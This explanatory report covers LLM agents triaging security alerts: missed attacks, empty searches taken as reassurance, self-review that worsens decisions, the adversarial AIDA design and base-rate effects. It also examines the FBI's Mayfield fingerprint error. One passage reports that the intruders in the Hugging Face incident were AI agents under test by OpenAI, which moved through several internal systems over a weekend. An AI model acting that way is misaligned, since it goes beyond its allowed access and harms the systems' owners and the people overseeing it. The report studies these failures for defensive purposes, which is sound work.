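| Method | How it reaches a decision | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | Benign alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and decides in one pass | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| ReAct | Chooses each search in light of the last result | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
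| Self-Consistency | Takes the majority of three ReAct investigations | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its decision | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

Every method missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The simplest method missed the fewest and also used the fewest tokens, about 5,000 per alert compared with 33,000 for Chain-of-Verification.

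Direct-Prompt was still right about 92.6% of all alerts, because most were benign and it dismissed nearly all of those. Overall agreement is therefore a poor measure of safety. Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026) reports that Stellar Cyber's triage software closed 8,047 alerts on its own in customer trials and reached the same verdict as humans 99.7% of the time. That percentage doesn't show how many of the disagreements involved real attacks.

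The miss rates also need careful reading because all 225 alerts belong to one attack campaign. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of them, as the attacker's software probed a website for hidden pages and weaknesses. Direct-Prompt escalated 134 of the campaign's alerts, so analysts would probably have noticed the attack. An attack step that raises only one or two alerts is easier to miss entirely. The sample contained only two alerts about the attacker gaining higher privileges, too few to measure how well the methods handle such steps.

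The two web-error rules also never fired on benign activity in this sample. A fixed instruction to escalate every alert from them would have caught 220 of the 225 attack alerts with no false alarms. The agents had no access to this information, and broken links on a busy public website would trigger the same errors. The test covers a narrow range of attacks, and GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so its miss rates are weak evidence of how often current products fail.

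Chen and colleagues found lower miss rates in alerts from a large company's security centre. Without company-specific guidance, DeepSeek-V3.2 missed between 0% and 23% of the alerts that analysts had escalated, depending on the type of alert. For phishing, it missed only about 2%, but it escalated almost everything and closed only about 9 of 84 benign alerts. The study treated the analysts' decisions as correct, so the miss rates leave out any attack that the analysts also missed.

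### An empty search taken as reassurance

Tsegai and colleagues then examined the searches behind each decision. When ReAct's searches found no records, it dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts (69 of 70). When at least one search found records, it dismissed 30.3% (47 of 155). Self-Refine dismissed 96.2% and 37.6%, respectively, and Direct-Prompt 80.0% and 27.6%.

An empty result means only that one search found nothing. A scanning program, for example, may request thousands of possible page addresses from a website, each only once. A search for one of those addresses finds no other activity, while a search for the computer that sent the requests shows the whole scan. An agent that runs only the first search and concludes that the request was an isolated event has misread the result.

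Empty searches seem to have given the agents no real grounds for closing an alert. Across the five methods, agents dismissed the alert in 1,148 investigations without having found any records, and 211 of these (18.4%) involved attack alerts. Attack alerts made up 18.0% of the sample, so these dismissals were no safer than closing alerts at random. When at least one search had found records, about 9% of dismissals were wrong.

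None of the five methods checked whether an agent had searched widely enough before it closed an alert. In four of them, agents made fewer successful searches before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. With ReAct, they averaged 0.92 before dismissing and 1.24 before escalating. Some difference is natural, since finding something suspicious is a reason to escalate, but agents usually had less evidence when they dismissed an alert, which is the more dangerous decision to get wrong.

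### Why the association doesn't prove cause

The agents chose their own searches, so an empty result and a wrong dismissal may have the same cause. When an attack step leaves few traces, searches find fewer records and the agent has less evidence to judge by. An agent that already considers an alert harmless may also search less carefully.

The same problem affects the results for repeated searches. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. An agent that finds convincing evidence early has little reason to go on searching, so longer investigations will more often involve difficult alerts. The drop could reflect that difference in difficulty, or each empty result could have reassured the agent.

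Tsegai and colleagues use the benign alerts as a comparison. Finding no records changed the dismissal rate for these alerts by at most 2.8 percentage points. This is weak evidence, because the methods dismissed about 97% of benign alerts overall and the rate had little room to rise. Comparing ReAct with Direct-Prompt is more informative. Each missed 47 attack alerts after finding records, but after finding none, ReAct missed 69 and Direct-Prompt missed 44, which accounts for ReAct's entire disadvantage.

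A direct test would give an agent the same alert with and without the surrounding records. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment outside security in *When Absence Is Evidence*. For instance, they showed models a list of paper titles from a conference, none containing a certain phrase, and asked whether any paper at the conference had that phrase in its title. The right answer was "no" when the list was described as the complete official index, but "unknown" when the same list was described as the top 20 results of a keyword search or as covering only part of the conference.

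Without further instructions, the three models answered "no" in 37% to 76% of the cases where the evidence didn't cover the whole question. They did worst when they had to infer from the kind of source that a list was incomplete, giving the right answer at most 28% of the time across the main sets of instructions. Explaining the rule helped, but asking the models to check their own answers did not help consistently. The self-check made one model so cautious that it often answered "unknown" when the evidence was complete, and made the other two slightly more likely to answer "no" without sufficient evidence.

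This experiment shows that models can mistake an incomplete search for proof of absence when nothing else differs. It used small models and no security logs, so it can't show how many of the 211 dismissals had this cause. Empty searches can't explain most of the missed alerts, because 391 of the 602 wrong dismissals across the five methods came after at least one search had found records.

### Repeated sampling and self-review

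Self-Consistency, which ran three separate ReAct investigations and took the majority decision, missed slightly more attack alerts than a single ReAct run. The single run caught 48.4% of the attack alerts, and Self-Consistency caught 45.8%. Three independent runs that were each right 48.4% of the time would reach a correct majority about 47.7% of the time, which is close to the Self-Consistency result. On benign alerts, where most runs were right, voting cut false alarms from 15 to 3.

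Self-review did more damage. After criticising its own work, Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 that were wrong and making 79 right ones wrong. In 73 of the changes, it escalated an alert it had first dismissed, and at least 57 of those alerts were benign. The review also reduced the number of attack alerts caught from 116 to 110.

Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 wrong decisions but made 132 correct ones wrong. The number of attack alerts it escalated fell from 121 before its review to 67 after. The total number of escalated alerts barely changed, from 137 to 136, so someone monitoring only the analysts' workload would not have noticed the problem.

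This happened partly because the reviews had far more correct decisions to break than wrong ones to repair. Before the review, both methods were right about roughly 90% of alerts. If Self-Refine had chosen the 95 decisions it reversed at random, it would have repaired about 9, and Chain-of-Verification would have repaired about 15 of its 157. The reviews did better than chance, but a review increases the number of correct decisions only if more than half of its changes are right.

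Tsegai and colleagues attribute the losses to review in the same context, where the model rereads the records and reasoning behind its first decision. Self-Refine retrieved no new record in 74 of its 95 reversals and only reinterpreted what it already had. This explanation is plausible, but none of the five methods used a reviewer with a fresh context, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the shared context from that of the review instructions.

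### Attack alerts that every method missed

The five methods' errors partly overlapped. All five missed the same 26 attack alerts and caught the same 32. If their errors had been independent, about 9 alerts would have escaped every method. The most that could have escaped every method was 91, because the best method missed 91.

No method had access to another's output, so the overlap must come from what they had in common. They used the same model and search tools, and some alerts were probably harder than others. Twenty of the 26 came from a scan for weaknesses in WordPress, the software that ran the website. For two of the 26, the recording also contained a benign log line that was identical apart from its timestamp and process number, so the line alone could not show whether it came from the attack.

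Each of the other 199 attack alerts, or 88.4% of all attack alerts, was caught by at least one method. A security centre could therefore run all five methods and escalate any alert that at least one of them flagged. But this would also escalate 143 benign alerts and send 27% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 11% for Direct-Prompt alone.

Tsegai and colleagues conclude that much of the loss depends on how an investigation is organised. Chance may also play a part, because each method investigated each alert only once, and a second run might have caught some of the alerts it missed.

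### Dismissed warnings on real networks

Automated security tools sometimes mark a real infection as resolved. The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026) describes a vendor's analysis in which memory scans following 82,000 alerts found 2,600 active infections. The protection software on the affected machines had already marked 51% of them as "mitigated". The figures don't identify individual incidents or show that a language model made the decisions, and the vendor has an interest in showing that other companies' tools miss threats.

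In one well-documented case, AI triage helped to detect a real attack instead of dismissing it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a language model sorted signals from the security logs of the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, and that the connections between those signals exposed an intrusion in July 2026. However, the attackers had already spent a weekend moving through several internal systems. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

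The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing. People had missed an earlier chance to intervene. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on-call staff investigated an alert about two weeks beforehand and advised that the test could continue. In *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone report that the company admitted early signals could have prompted a faster response.

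### When another agent inherits the dismissal

All five methods used a single investigator or repeated samples of one, so no agent passed a false conclusion to another. The study shows how a misreading can arise that agents in a team could then pass on, but it doesn't measure that spread.

This could happen in *CORTEX*, where one agent chooses how to investigate, others search the logs and outside sources, and a coordinating agent combines their findings into a decision. Suppose a searching agent looks for one URL within a five-minute window and finds nothing. If it reports "no related activity", the coordinating agent can't determine how narrow the search was. The agents check each other's claims, but this helps only if the checking agent has a record of what the search covered or runs a wider one.

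An agent investigating a second alert from the same computer may also see that another agent dismissed the first as harmless, and take this as evidence that the computer is safe. Suppose an attack raises three alerts and each investigation has ReAct's 51.6% chance of missing the attack. If the investigations are independent, all three will miss it about 14% of the time. If the later agents adopt the first agent's conclusion, all three will miss it 51.6% of the time. Real cases would probably fall in between, since alerts from the same attack are often difficult for the same reasons.

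Tsegai and colleagues saw an error spread between agents once when they tested their redesigned team on a different recorded attack. The investigating agent searched for a page address that appeared only once in a scan, found nothing except the original alert, and decided to dismiss it. Two other agents, which could not run searches themselves, reviewed the decision and agreed.

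## A security team of agents designed to challenge its own conclusions

None of the five triage methods checked whether an agent had searched widely enough before dismissing an alert, and agents that reviewed their own work usually made it worse. Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to avoid both problems. It divides the work among four roles. The Strategist plans the investigation and proposes a decision, the Executor runs the searches, the Adversary looks for faults in the proposal, and the Judge decides. The Executor is an ordinary program, and the other three are agents that run on the same language model.

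### One alert from start to finish

The paper follows a harmless alert through the system. A detection rule fired because a user had logged in to a mail server from an address inside the company's network. The alert's severity was only 3 out of 15.

The Strategist requested records of related activity. The Executor searched the SIEM and found seven successful logins to the account from one address within three minutes. The Strategist then had to commit to a conclusion and cite its evidence. It proposed escalating the alert, with 95% confidence, because logins so close together looked automated.

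The Adversary received this conclusion and the search results, but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It pointed out that the records contained no failed login and no login from outside the network. A mail program that keeps reconnecting would leave the same pattern. The Judge compared both arguments with the evidence and dismissed the alert.

The Judge could instead have ordered another round and named the missing evidence, though it has to decide after the third round. In each round, the Strategist may make up to five searches before it must commit.

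The Executor and the agents write everything to a shared record, the Investigation Ledger. They can add entries but cannot change or delete them, so a first conclusion stays visible even if a later round overturns it. The ledger records which operation produced each search result, and it distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed. This preserves the provenance that the financial chain in the Boeing example lost.

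However, the ledger holds only what the Strategist chose to look up, and the Adversary and the Judge cannot run searches. The Adversary also knows the proposed conclusion before it begins its review. The review is therefore more independent than self-review, but not fully independent. It also lacks an outside source of information, as did the late verifier that brought no benefit in the MINT debates.

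### A stricter standard for dismissal

The Judge may escalate an alert if there is concrete evidence of malicious activity. To dismiss one, it needs either positive evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the case. A search that finds nothing is not enough. The standards differ because a missed attack does more harm than a false alarm.

The agents averaged 2.78 successful searches before dismissing an alert and 1.93 before escalating one. Four of the five earlier methods made more successful searches before escalating. AIDA also never decided on an attack alert without first finding some records.

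The Judge's written instructions are looser than this description of the standard, because they also allow it to dismiss an alert when the alert itself shows no sign of attacker tools, reconnaissance or unusual behaviour. A scanning program can often be recognised from its requests, but an intruder with a stolen password can set off an alert that looks entirely ordinary.

### Fewer missed attacks

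Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA on the same 1,247 alerts as the five earlier methods, again with GPT-4.1. AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%), compared with 91 (40.4%) for Direct-Prompt, the best of the five. It sent 230 alerts (18.4% of the total) to analysts, and only 12 of those were benign.

The paper's main measure is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of escalated alerts that are attacks) and recall (the share of attack alerts that the system escalates). AIDA caught 218 attacks, with 12 false alarms and 7 misses, so its F1 score is (2 × 218) ÷ (2 × 218 + 12 + 7), or 0.958. Direct-Prompt scored 0.744.

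The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times and was right every time, whereas Self-Refine's reviews had spoiled more decisions than they corrected. With only 31 cases, the Judge's true success rate could plausibly be as low as 89%, but the result is a clear improvement over Self-Refine.

All 31 cases were benign alerts that the Strategist had wanted to escalate. The challenge and the judgment therefore prevented 31 false alarms but recovered no missed attacks. If the Strategist's proposals had stood, AIDA would still have missed 7 attacks, but it would have raised 43 false alarms and had an F1 score of about 0.90. In each of the seven missed attacks, the Adversary rated the strength of its objection at 0.2 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. The three agents share a model and a set of search results, so they can easily make the same error.

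No investigation in this test went beyond the first round, so the result says nothing about whether ordering more searches helps.

### What each role contributed

Tsegai and colleagues also removed roles one at a time and tested the team on a subset of 54 attack alerts and 246 benign ones. The counts below are calculated from the paper's rates.

| Version | Who decides | Attacks missed (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) | F1 | Tokens per alert |
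|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist only | Strategist | 4 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| No Judge | Adversary | 3 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
| No Adversary | Judge | 2 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
| Full AIDA | Judge | 4 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

Only the difference between full AIDA and the version without a Judge is too large to attribute to chance. An agent whose task is to find faults seems to be a poor choice to make the final decision. The evidence that the Adversary helps is much weaker. Adding it to the Strategist and the Judge more than doubled token use and raised F1 by 0.006, which could easily be chance.

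The Strategist working alone missed only 4 of 54 attacks, so most of the improvement over the earlier methods came before any challenge. Part of this is probably due to its instructions, which are to try broader searches when the first ones find little, and to escalate if the alert itself contains traces of an attacker's tools, even without supporting records. The researchers adjusted these instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recorded attack. The paper does not report giving the earlier methods the same advice. Running Direct-Prompt with the Strategist's instructions would show how much of the gain depends on them.

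The full system cost about $0.109 per alert, compared with $0.016 for Direct-Prompt, and took 12.7 seconds per alert. Challenging only some decisions can save money. In a system that Zane tried on 60 alerts from a working security centre, a challenger reviews only high-severity alerts and low-confidence verdicts. That rule would have skipped the mail-server alert, which was low-severity and which the Strategist misjudged with 95% confidence.

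Qwen3.5 9B, a cheaper model that anyone can download, matched GPT-4.1's F1 score of 0.952 on the subset with only 9 billion parameters. A company could run such a model on its own computers and keep its logs private. But the choice of model matters a lot, and size is a poor guide. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.656 and GPT-OSS 120B scored 0.717, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.098. In the extra rounds, which GPT-4.1 never used, GPT-OSS corrected seven wrong decisions and kept all its correct ones. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 18 but changed 33 correct decisions to wrong ones.

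### A simple rule that scores higher

A fixed instruction to escalate every alert from the two web-server rules, and no other alerts, would have beaten AIDA on this test. It would have made 5 errors, all missed attacks, compared with AIDA's 19, and its F1 score would have been 0.989. The agents could not have found this shortcut, because each investigation began with a single alert and the correct labels were hidden from them.

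But some signs were visible without the labels. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) ranked alerts from the same recorded attack by the severity level that comes with each detection rule. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen attack alert ranks above a randomly chosen benign one, which is 0.5 for a random order. Severity alone scored 0.99, and counting how many alerts the same machine had raised at about the same time scored 1.00. These figures cover only alerts based on the computers' own logs, which make up most of the total.

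Severity was not reliable in general, scoring between 0.50 and 0.53 on three of the eight alert collections the team tested. The high score therefore mainly shows that attacks in this recording stood out. Uetz and colleagues argue that any triage system based on language models should beat such simple methods to justify its cost. Their own combination of five simple signals averaged 0.92 across the eight collections and processed 413 alerts per second on a desktop computer. Tsegai and colleagues compared AIDA only with other ways of using a language model.

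The test also provides little evidence about attacks other than the two web scans, which produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts. AIDA caught 217 of those 220, compared with 133 for Direct-Prompt. Of the other five, AIDA missed all three from a scan for network services and caught one of the two in which the attacker gained higher privileges. Direct-Prompt also caught one of the five. AIDA's advantage therefore came entirely from recognising web scans, though five alerts are too few to show that it is weak against other attacks.

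A second recording offers somewhat better evidence. It includes password cracking, remote commands and data theft, and only 20 of its 337 sampled alerts came from the attack. With unchanged instructions, AIDA caught 19 of the 20 and raised two false alarms. It missed the narrow search that all three agents accepted. The Judge overruled the Strategist on seven harmless mail logins and was right each time. But with so few attack alerts, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. The paper also does not break the result down by type of attack, and both recordings come from the same family of simulated company networks.

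### Ten attacks in 10,000 alerts

In the main test, 18% of alerts came from an attack, a far higher share than real security teams see. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement at one large organisation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

Suppose a team receives 10,000 alerts and 10 of them come from attacks, which is ten times that rate. AIDA escalated 218 of 225 attack alerts in the test, so it would catch 9.7 of the 10 on average. It escalated 12 of 1,022 benign alerts, or 1.17%, so it would raise about 117 false alarms among the other 9,990.

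| | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of escalated alerts that are attacks | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 6.0 | 4.0 | 10 | 38% | 0.46 |
| AIDA | 9.7 | 0.3 | 117 | 7.6% | 0.14 |

Analysts would have 127 alerts to examine instead of 10,000. If each took ten minutes, that would be about 21 hours of work, more than 19 of them spent on false alarms. Nearly 95% of the alerts that AIDA escalated in the test were attacks, but in this scenario fewer than 8% would be, even though the system makes the same proportion of mistakes. This is the base-rate fallacy. When attacks are rare, even a small error rate on harmless alerts produces more false alarms than there are attacks.

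The F1 ranking also reverses. Direct-Prompt would score higher than AIDA despite missing four out of ten attacks, because F1 weights false alarms and missed attacks equally. A security team would probably prefer AIDA, which catches one more attack for every 29 extra false alarms.

The share of dismissed alerts that are benign is an equally poor guide. AIDA scored 99.3% in the test, but in this example a program that dismissed every alert would score 99.9%.

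These estimates assume that the test rates would hold on another network. Chance alone could make the number of false alarms anywhere from about 67 to 204. The mix of alerts adds more uncertainty, because three repetitive rules produced 96% of the benign alerts in the test. The estimate of 0.3 missed attacks is the least certain number in the table, because it assumes that nearly all attacks are web scans.

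### Specialists and tests on other data

*CORTEX*, the team of triage agents proposed in October 2025, divides the work by subject instead of having agents challenge a proposed decision. One agent assigns the alert to one or more of seven procedures, such as those for changed passwords or for logins from places too far apart for the user to have travelled between them in time. If any procedure calls for escalation, the team escalates the alert.

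This rule protects a correct minority, which the medical teams often failed to do when a coordinating agent counted votes, but it also produces more false alarms. If three procedures each wrongly escalate 4% of benign alerts and their errors are independent, the team will escalate 11.5% of them. *CORTEX* also lists "insufficient evidence" among its reasons for treating an alert as needing no action, whereas AIDA's Judge is supposed to ask for more evidence then.

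On investigations from real companies, *CORTEX* scored an F1 of 0.78 for alerts that needed action, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. Its reported false-positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for the single agent, but its median time per alert was 152 seconds rather than 45. Its F1 was lower than AIDA's, but it was tested on different and much more varied alerts, so the scores don't show that it is worse. The paper doesn't report a separate rate of missed attacks.

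*I2C-GRPO* (Zloof, Shuster and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer system on a different network from the one used in training. A small model learned to choose the questions in an investigation, and a separate Critique Agent checked the conclusion. The training data came from a simulated attack from 2000, and the test data came from an independent recording from 2018. The system reached an F1 score of 0.869 and wrongly escalated 4.9% of benign alerts, compared with 16.4% for GPT-5-mini. At 4.9%, the team in the example would receive about 490 false alarms. The test covered only attempts to overwhelm a service with traffic. The Critique Agent stayed the same throughout, so the results don't show how much it contributed.

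Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026), in *SIR-Bench*, tested an agent at Amazon Web Services on 794 cases modelled on real cloud incidents, including stolen credentials and malicious files. It detected 97.1% of the attacks, about the same share as AIDA, but escalated 26.6% of the benign alerts. The team estimates that human analysts detect 85% to 90% of attacks, with 20% to 30% false alarms. In the example, the agent's rates would produce roughly 2,660 false alarms for 10 attacks. That figure is too high for everyday alerts, because the team designed the benign cases to look suspicious. The result still suggests that AIDA's false alarm rate of 1.17% is low partly because its recording contains thousands of routine logins and connections.

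Chen and colleagues made the unequal standard a fixed requirement in *REFINE*. Their system repeatedly rewrites its triage guidance and accepts a version only if it catches every attack in a set of past alerts. If no version passes, every alert goes to a human. On later alerts from the same company, the guidance still caught every threat in three of four categories. In the fourth, suspicious programs running on computers, it missed an average of about 12 of 60 threats.

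## The Mayfield fingerprint error and the examiners who confirmed it

In 2004 the FBI linked Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, to a terrorist attack in Madrid through a fingerprint that another man had left. The case involves human examiners and no AI agents, but it belongs here because an official inquiry recorded how misread details in the print passed several checks. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, which investigates the department's own agencies, published the inquiry's report in 2006. By then the FBI had the other man's prints, so the inquiry could check each feature the examiners had marked.

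### The search and the arrest

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people (Ryan, 2006, *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest*). Near one of the stations, Spanish police found a van containing a blue plastic bag of detonators. They judged two of the fingerprints on the bag clear enough to identify someone. The police sent images of the prints to the FBI, and the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case* describes what happened next.

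Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint units, marked seven features on one of the prints and searched databases covering more than 47 million people. The search of the criminal file returned 20 candidates, ranked by similarity. Green decided the fourth was a match and stopped comparing the rest. That candidate print came from Mayfield's left index finger. Police had taken it in 1985, when he was a teenager, after an arrest that led to no conviction.

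A second examiner, John Massey, verified the match on 19 March, and the FBI began watching Mayfield around the clock that afternoon. The FBI had little other evidence against him. The other usable print on the bag was not his, and investigators found no sign that he had recently been abroad.

On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was "negativo". Two days later, before finding out why the Spanish disagreed, the FBI's laboratory said it was absolutely confident in the match. Michael Wieners, a unit chief at the laboratory, then flew to Madrid to explain the match. The Spanish agreed only to examine the print again. But the FBI wrote in its affidavit that US officials believed the Spanish were "satisfied" with the identification, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Ignored Spain's Doubt on Fingerprint*. The Inspector General found that the affidavit's ambiguous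 account of the meeting apparently led the judge to think the Spanish had accepted the match.

The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May as a material witness, someone a court may detain to secure their testimony. He spent two weeks in custody, until the Spanish police attributed the print to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The FBI withdrew its identification and apologised.

### Features that were not in the print

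A latent print is a fingerprint that someone leaves by accident. It is usually smaller and less clear than a known print, which officials take under controlled conditions. Examiners compare the places where a ridge ends or splits in two, checking each feature's type, position and direction, and the number of ridges between it and the next one.

Examiners should study the latent print first, because a clear print can lead them to see the same details in a blurred one, even when those details aren't there. The FBI knew of this danger. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Background for the Office of the Inspector General's Analysis of Fingerprint Issues* quotes 2002 testimony in which a unit chief at the FBI laboratory explained it. But the laboratory did not require examiners to write down what they saw in the latent print before they looked at a suspect's print.

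Green charted 15 features that the latent print and Mayfield's finger seemed to share. The Justice Department's *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes* compares them with Daoud's prints. Ten really were in roughly the right place for both men, with the same number of ridges between them, which was an extraordinary coincidence. The other five had no counterpart on Daoud's finger. They were blurs or breaks that Green had mistaken for ridge features, and none was among the seven he had marked before the search.

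Those seven marks are the best surviving record of what Green saw before he knew of Mayfield's print. After seeing it, he changed the type of four features and moved a fifth. All five changes brought the latent print closer to Mayfield's, and four of them replaced a correct reading with a wrong one. The table gives examples, numbered as on Green's chart.

| Feature | Before seeing Mayfield's print | After seeing it | On Daoud's finger |
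|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Split | Ending | Split |
| 5 | Split | Ending | Ending |
| 12 | Split | Ending | Split |
| 13 | Ending | Split | Ending |
| 6 | Not marked | Dot | Top edge of an enclosure |
| 7 | Not marked | Ending | No feature |

Feature 6 is a misreading in the strict sense. Daoud's finger had an enclosure, a ridge that splits and soon rejoins, but only part of it transferred to the bag, and Green read that part as a dot, a very short ridge. Feature 7 is closer to a fabrication, since the ridge on Daoud's finger simply continued.

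The Inspector General calls this circular reasoning. The ten real resemblances made Mayfield a serious candidate. The examiners then used his print to interpret the unclear parts of the latent print, and those interpretations seemed to confirm the match. Green told investigators that he routinely disregarded his first marks when he compared prints. He therefore never had to ask why his first reading had been wrong.

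The database search had made a close false match more likely because it looks for the most similar prints. Suppose one finger in 100 million resembles a blurred print this closely by chance. Comparing the print with one suspect's ten fingers would produce such a coincidence about once in ten million cases, while a search of 470 million fingers would produce about five coincidences. Ken Smith, an examiner who had reviewed 25 to 30 false identifications during 14 years on a certification board, told the Inspector General that all but one had begun with a computer search.

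### How the examiners explained the differences

Under the rules of the time, a single difference that an examiner could not explain ruled out a match. The inquiry listed 15 differences between the latent print and Mayfield's, the same number as the similarities Green had charted. The most obvious was in the upper left, where clear details matched nothing in Mayfield's known prints. Wieners said this area had given him "heartburn from the get-go".

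The examiners decided that the upper left of the print came from a separate touch, either by someone else or by a part of Mayfield's finger that his known prints did not show. A second touch usually leaves signs such as crossed or misaligned ridges. This print had none, and its ridges flowed consistently across the gap. The explanation was possible, but nothing in the print justified the certainty the FBI claimed.

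Other differences were smaller. One pair of features was 1.52 millimetres apart in the latent print and 1.09 millimetres apart in Mayfield's. Green attributed such differences to the finger slipping or twisting. But one distance was too long and another, in roughly the same direction, was too short, which a simple slip could not explain.

The Inspector General concluded that each explanation was plausible on its own, but that accepting all of them required too much rationalisation. If an identification depends on ten independent explanations, each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%.

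The examiners were less demanding about similarities. They relied on details as small as pores and the shapes of ridge edges, and overlooked many equally small details that did not fit. Wieners found a pair of tiny dots very persuasive. The dots appeared in one of Mayfield's known prints but not in another taken the same day or in those from 1985. None of these tiny details matched anything in Daoud's prints.

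### Four examiners who agreed

Several other people compared the prints before the Spanish police identified Daoud. Where the inquiry could establish what they knew, they had all heard of the FBI's conclusion.

| Who looked | Role | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Massey | Official verifier, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience | Agreed |
| Wieners | Unit chief who reviewed the match informally | Agreed |
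| Two other FBI examiners | Informal viewers | Noticed differences but did not finish |
| Spanish police | Outside laboratory | Disagreed |
| Kenneth Moses | Expert appointed by the court | Agreed |

Wieners admitted that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased his review. He had not carried out a full examination. It is harder to tell what influenced Massey, who declined to be interviewed and left no notes. An international panel of experts convened by the FBI in June 2004 considered both reviews "tainted" by knowledge of Green's conclusion. But the Inspector General found too little evidence to conclude that the verification procedure had caused the error. Massey had waited to see Mayfield's original print cards, which suggests that he did some checking of his own.

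The FBI lost useful doubts because nobody had to record them. One of the informal viewers found the comparison too difficult for the time available. Green showed the print to the other because he was proud of the match. That viewer did not believe that the upper left was a separate touch, but he returned the print and may have mentioned his concerns only in passing. A "peer review" of Green's report also checked its format rather than the match.

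Moses's agreement is the most interesting because he had no FBI career or colleagues to protect. The Inspector General took it as a sign that pressure within the laboratory did not explain the error. But an outsider can still be influenced by what he expects to find. Moses later said that "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". He had found eight matching features and had never seen or read of two people sharing so many. He had been unsure whether the upper left of the print came from the same finger. When two prominent features there didn't match Mayfield, he concluded that it might belong to a different finger or another person.

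Moses's agreement therefore doesn't show what a blind examiner, unaware of the FBI's conclusion, would have decided. It does suggest a limit to blind checking, because most of the features that persuaded him were among the ten real resemblances, which a blind examiner would also have seen. Blind checking also doesn't stop a suspect's print from influencing how an examiner reads the latent print.

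The Spanish police knew the FBI's conclusion and still disagreed, so knowing it did not make the error inevitable. They had reason to doubt it because an American seemed an unlikely accomplice of the other suspects, who were Moroccan. They also had a specific objection about the number of ridges between two points in the upper left of the print and the length of a small ridge there.

### What the FBI changed

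The examiners had broken no explicit rule. The Justice Department's *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses* reports that the governing standards come to only 11 pages and don't address circular reasoning. The Inspector General's office made 18 recommendations. Five years later, in *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), it closed 17 of them and left the last open pending a review of death penalty cases.

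The laboratory now required examiners to finish and document their reading of a latent print before they saw any known print. If they noticed something new during the comparison, they had to mark it on a second photograph, which kept the first reading intact. They also needed physical evidence for any explanation of a difference between the prints. For example, to attribute a difference to a second touch, they needed evidence such as misaligned ridges.

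The FBI added blind verification for cases that rested on a single print, though ordinary verifiers still knew the first examiner's conclusion. A supervisor chose the blind verifier from another team and supplied unmarked photographs. Blind verifiers also received cases in which the first examiner had found no match, because otherwise they could have inferred the conclusion from the request. The blind verifiers whom the Inspector General interviewed said they could not guess the first examiner's conclusion.

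The original recommendation was to mix decoy pairs of prints from different people into a small share of verifications. The laboratory tried to create decoys but found the work too slow. Decoys would have shown how often a verifier wrongly accepts a match, while routine blind checks only show how often two examiners disagree.

The FBI also had examiners blindly recheck 174 earlier identifications that rested on one print and a database search, and the examiners confirmed all of them. If these were a random sample, the rate of failed rechecks among all such identifications could still be as high as about 2%. An examiner could also repeat an error if the two prints were as similar as Mayfield's and Daoud's.

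The procedure for handling outside disagreement also changed. In April 2004, the examiners who had made the match reconsidered it themselves. Under the new procedure, managers had to document a dispute with another laboratory, and an examiner had to verify the resulting conclusion blind.

### Linear sequential unmasking

The FBI's new order of work resembles linear sequential unmasking, a method that the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues set out in *Context Management Toolbox* (2015). An examiner first studies only the crime-scene evidence and records its features, with a level of confidence for each, and then sees the suspect's data. The examiner can revise the analysis afterwards but must record any changes, and the method limits them, for example to features the examiner had marked as uncertain.

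Under this method, Green's chart would have looked much weaker. Five of the 15 features had no support in the latent print on its own, and Green had revised five of his seven original marks. A reviewer could have seen that much of the agreement appeared only after he looked at Mayfield's print.

A strict ban on changes would prevent some correct revisions, because a clear print sometimes helps an examiner read an unclear one. One of Green's five revisions was right, and some examiners told the Inspector General that they move back and forth between the two prints for this reason. Allowing limited revisions and marking them keeps that benefit and lets others know to give the later readings less weight. The FBI's rules preserved the first reading but did not require examiners to give less weight to features found later. Its training materials only advised caution.

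The method also takes time. Most database searches produce no match, so if examiners fully document every latent print, many of the records will never be used. In 2006 the Inspector General suggested a compromise in which examiners could glance through the candidates first and, if one looked promising, set it aside while they completed the record of the latent print. But a glance may be enough to suggest what to look for. The FBI chose the stricter order, in which examiners complete the record before they see any candidates.

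### How bias passes between examiners

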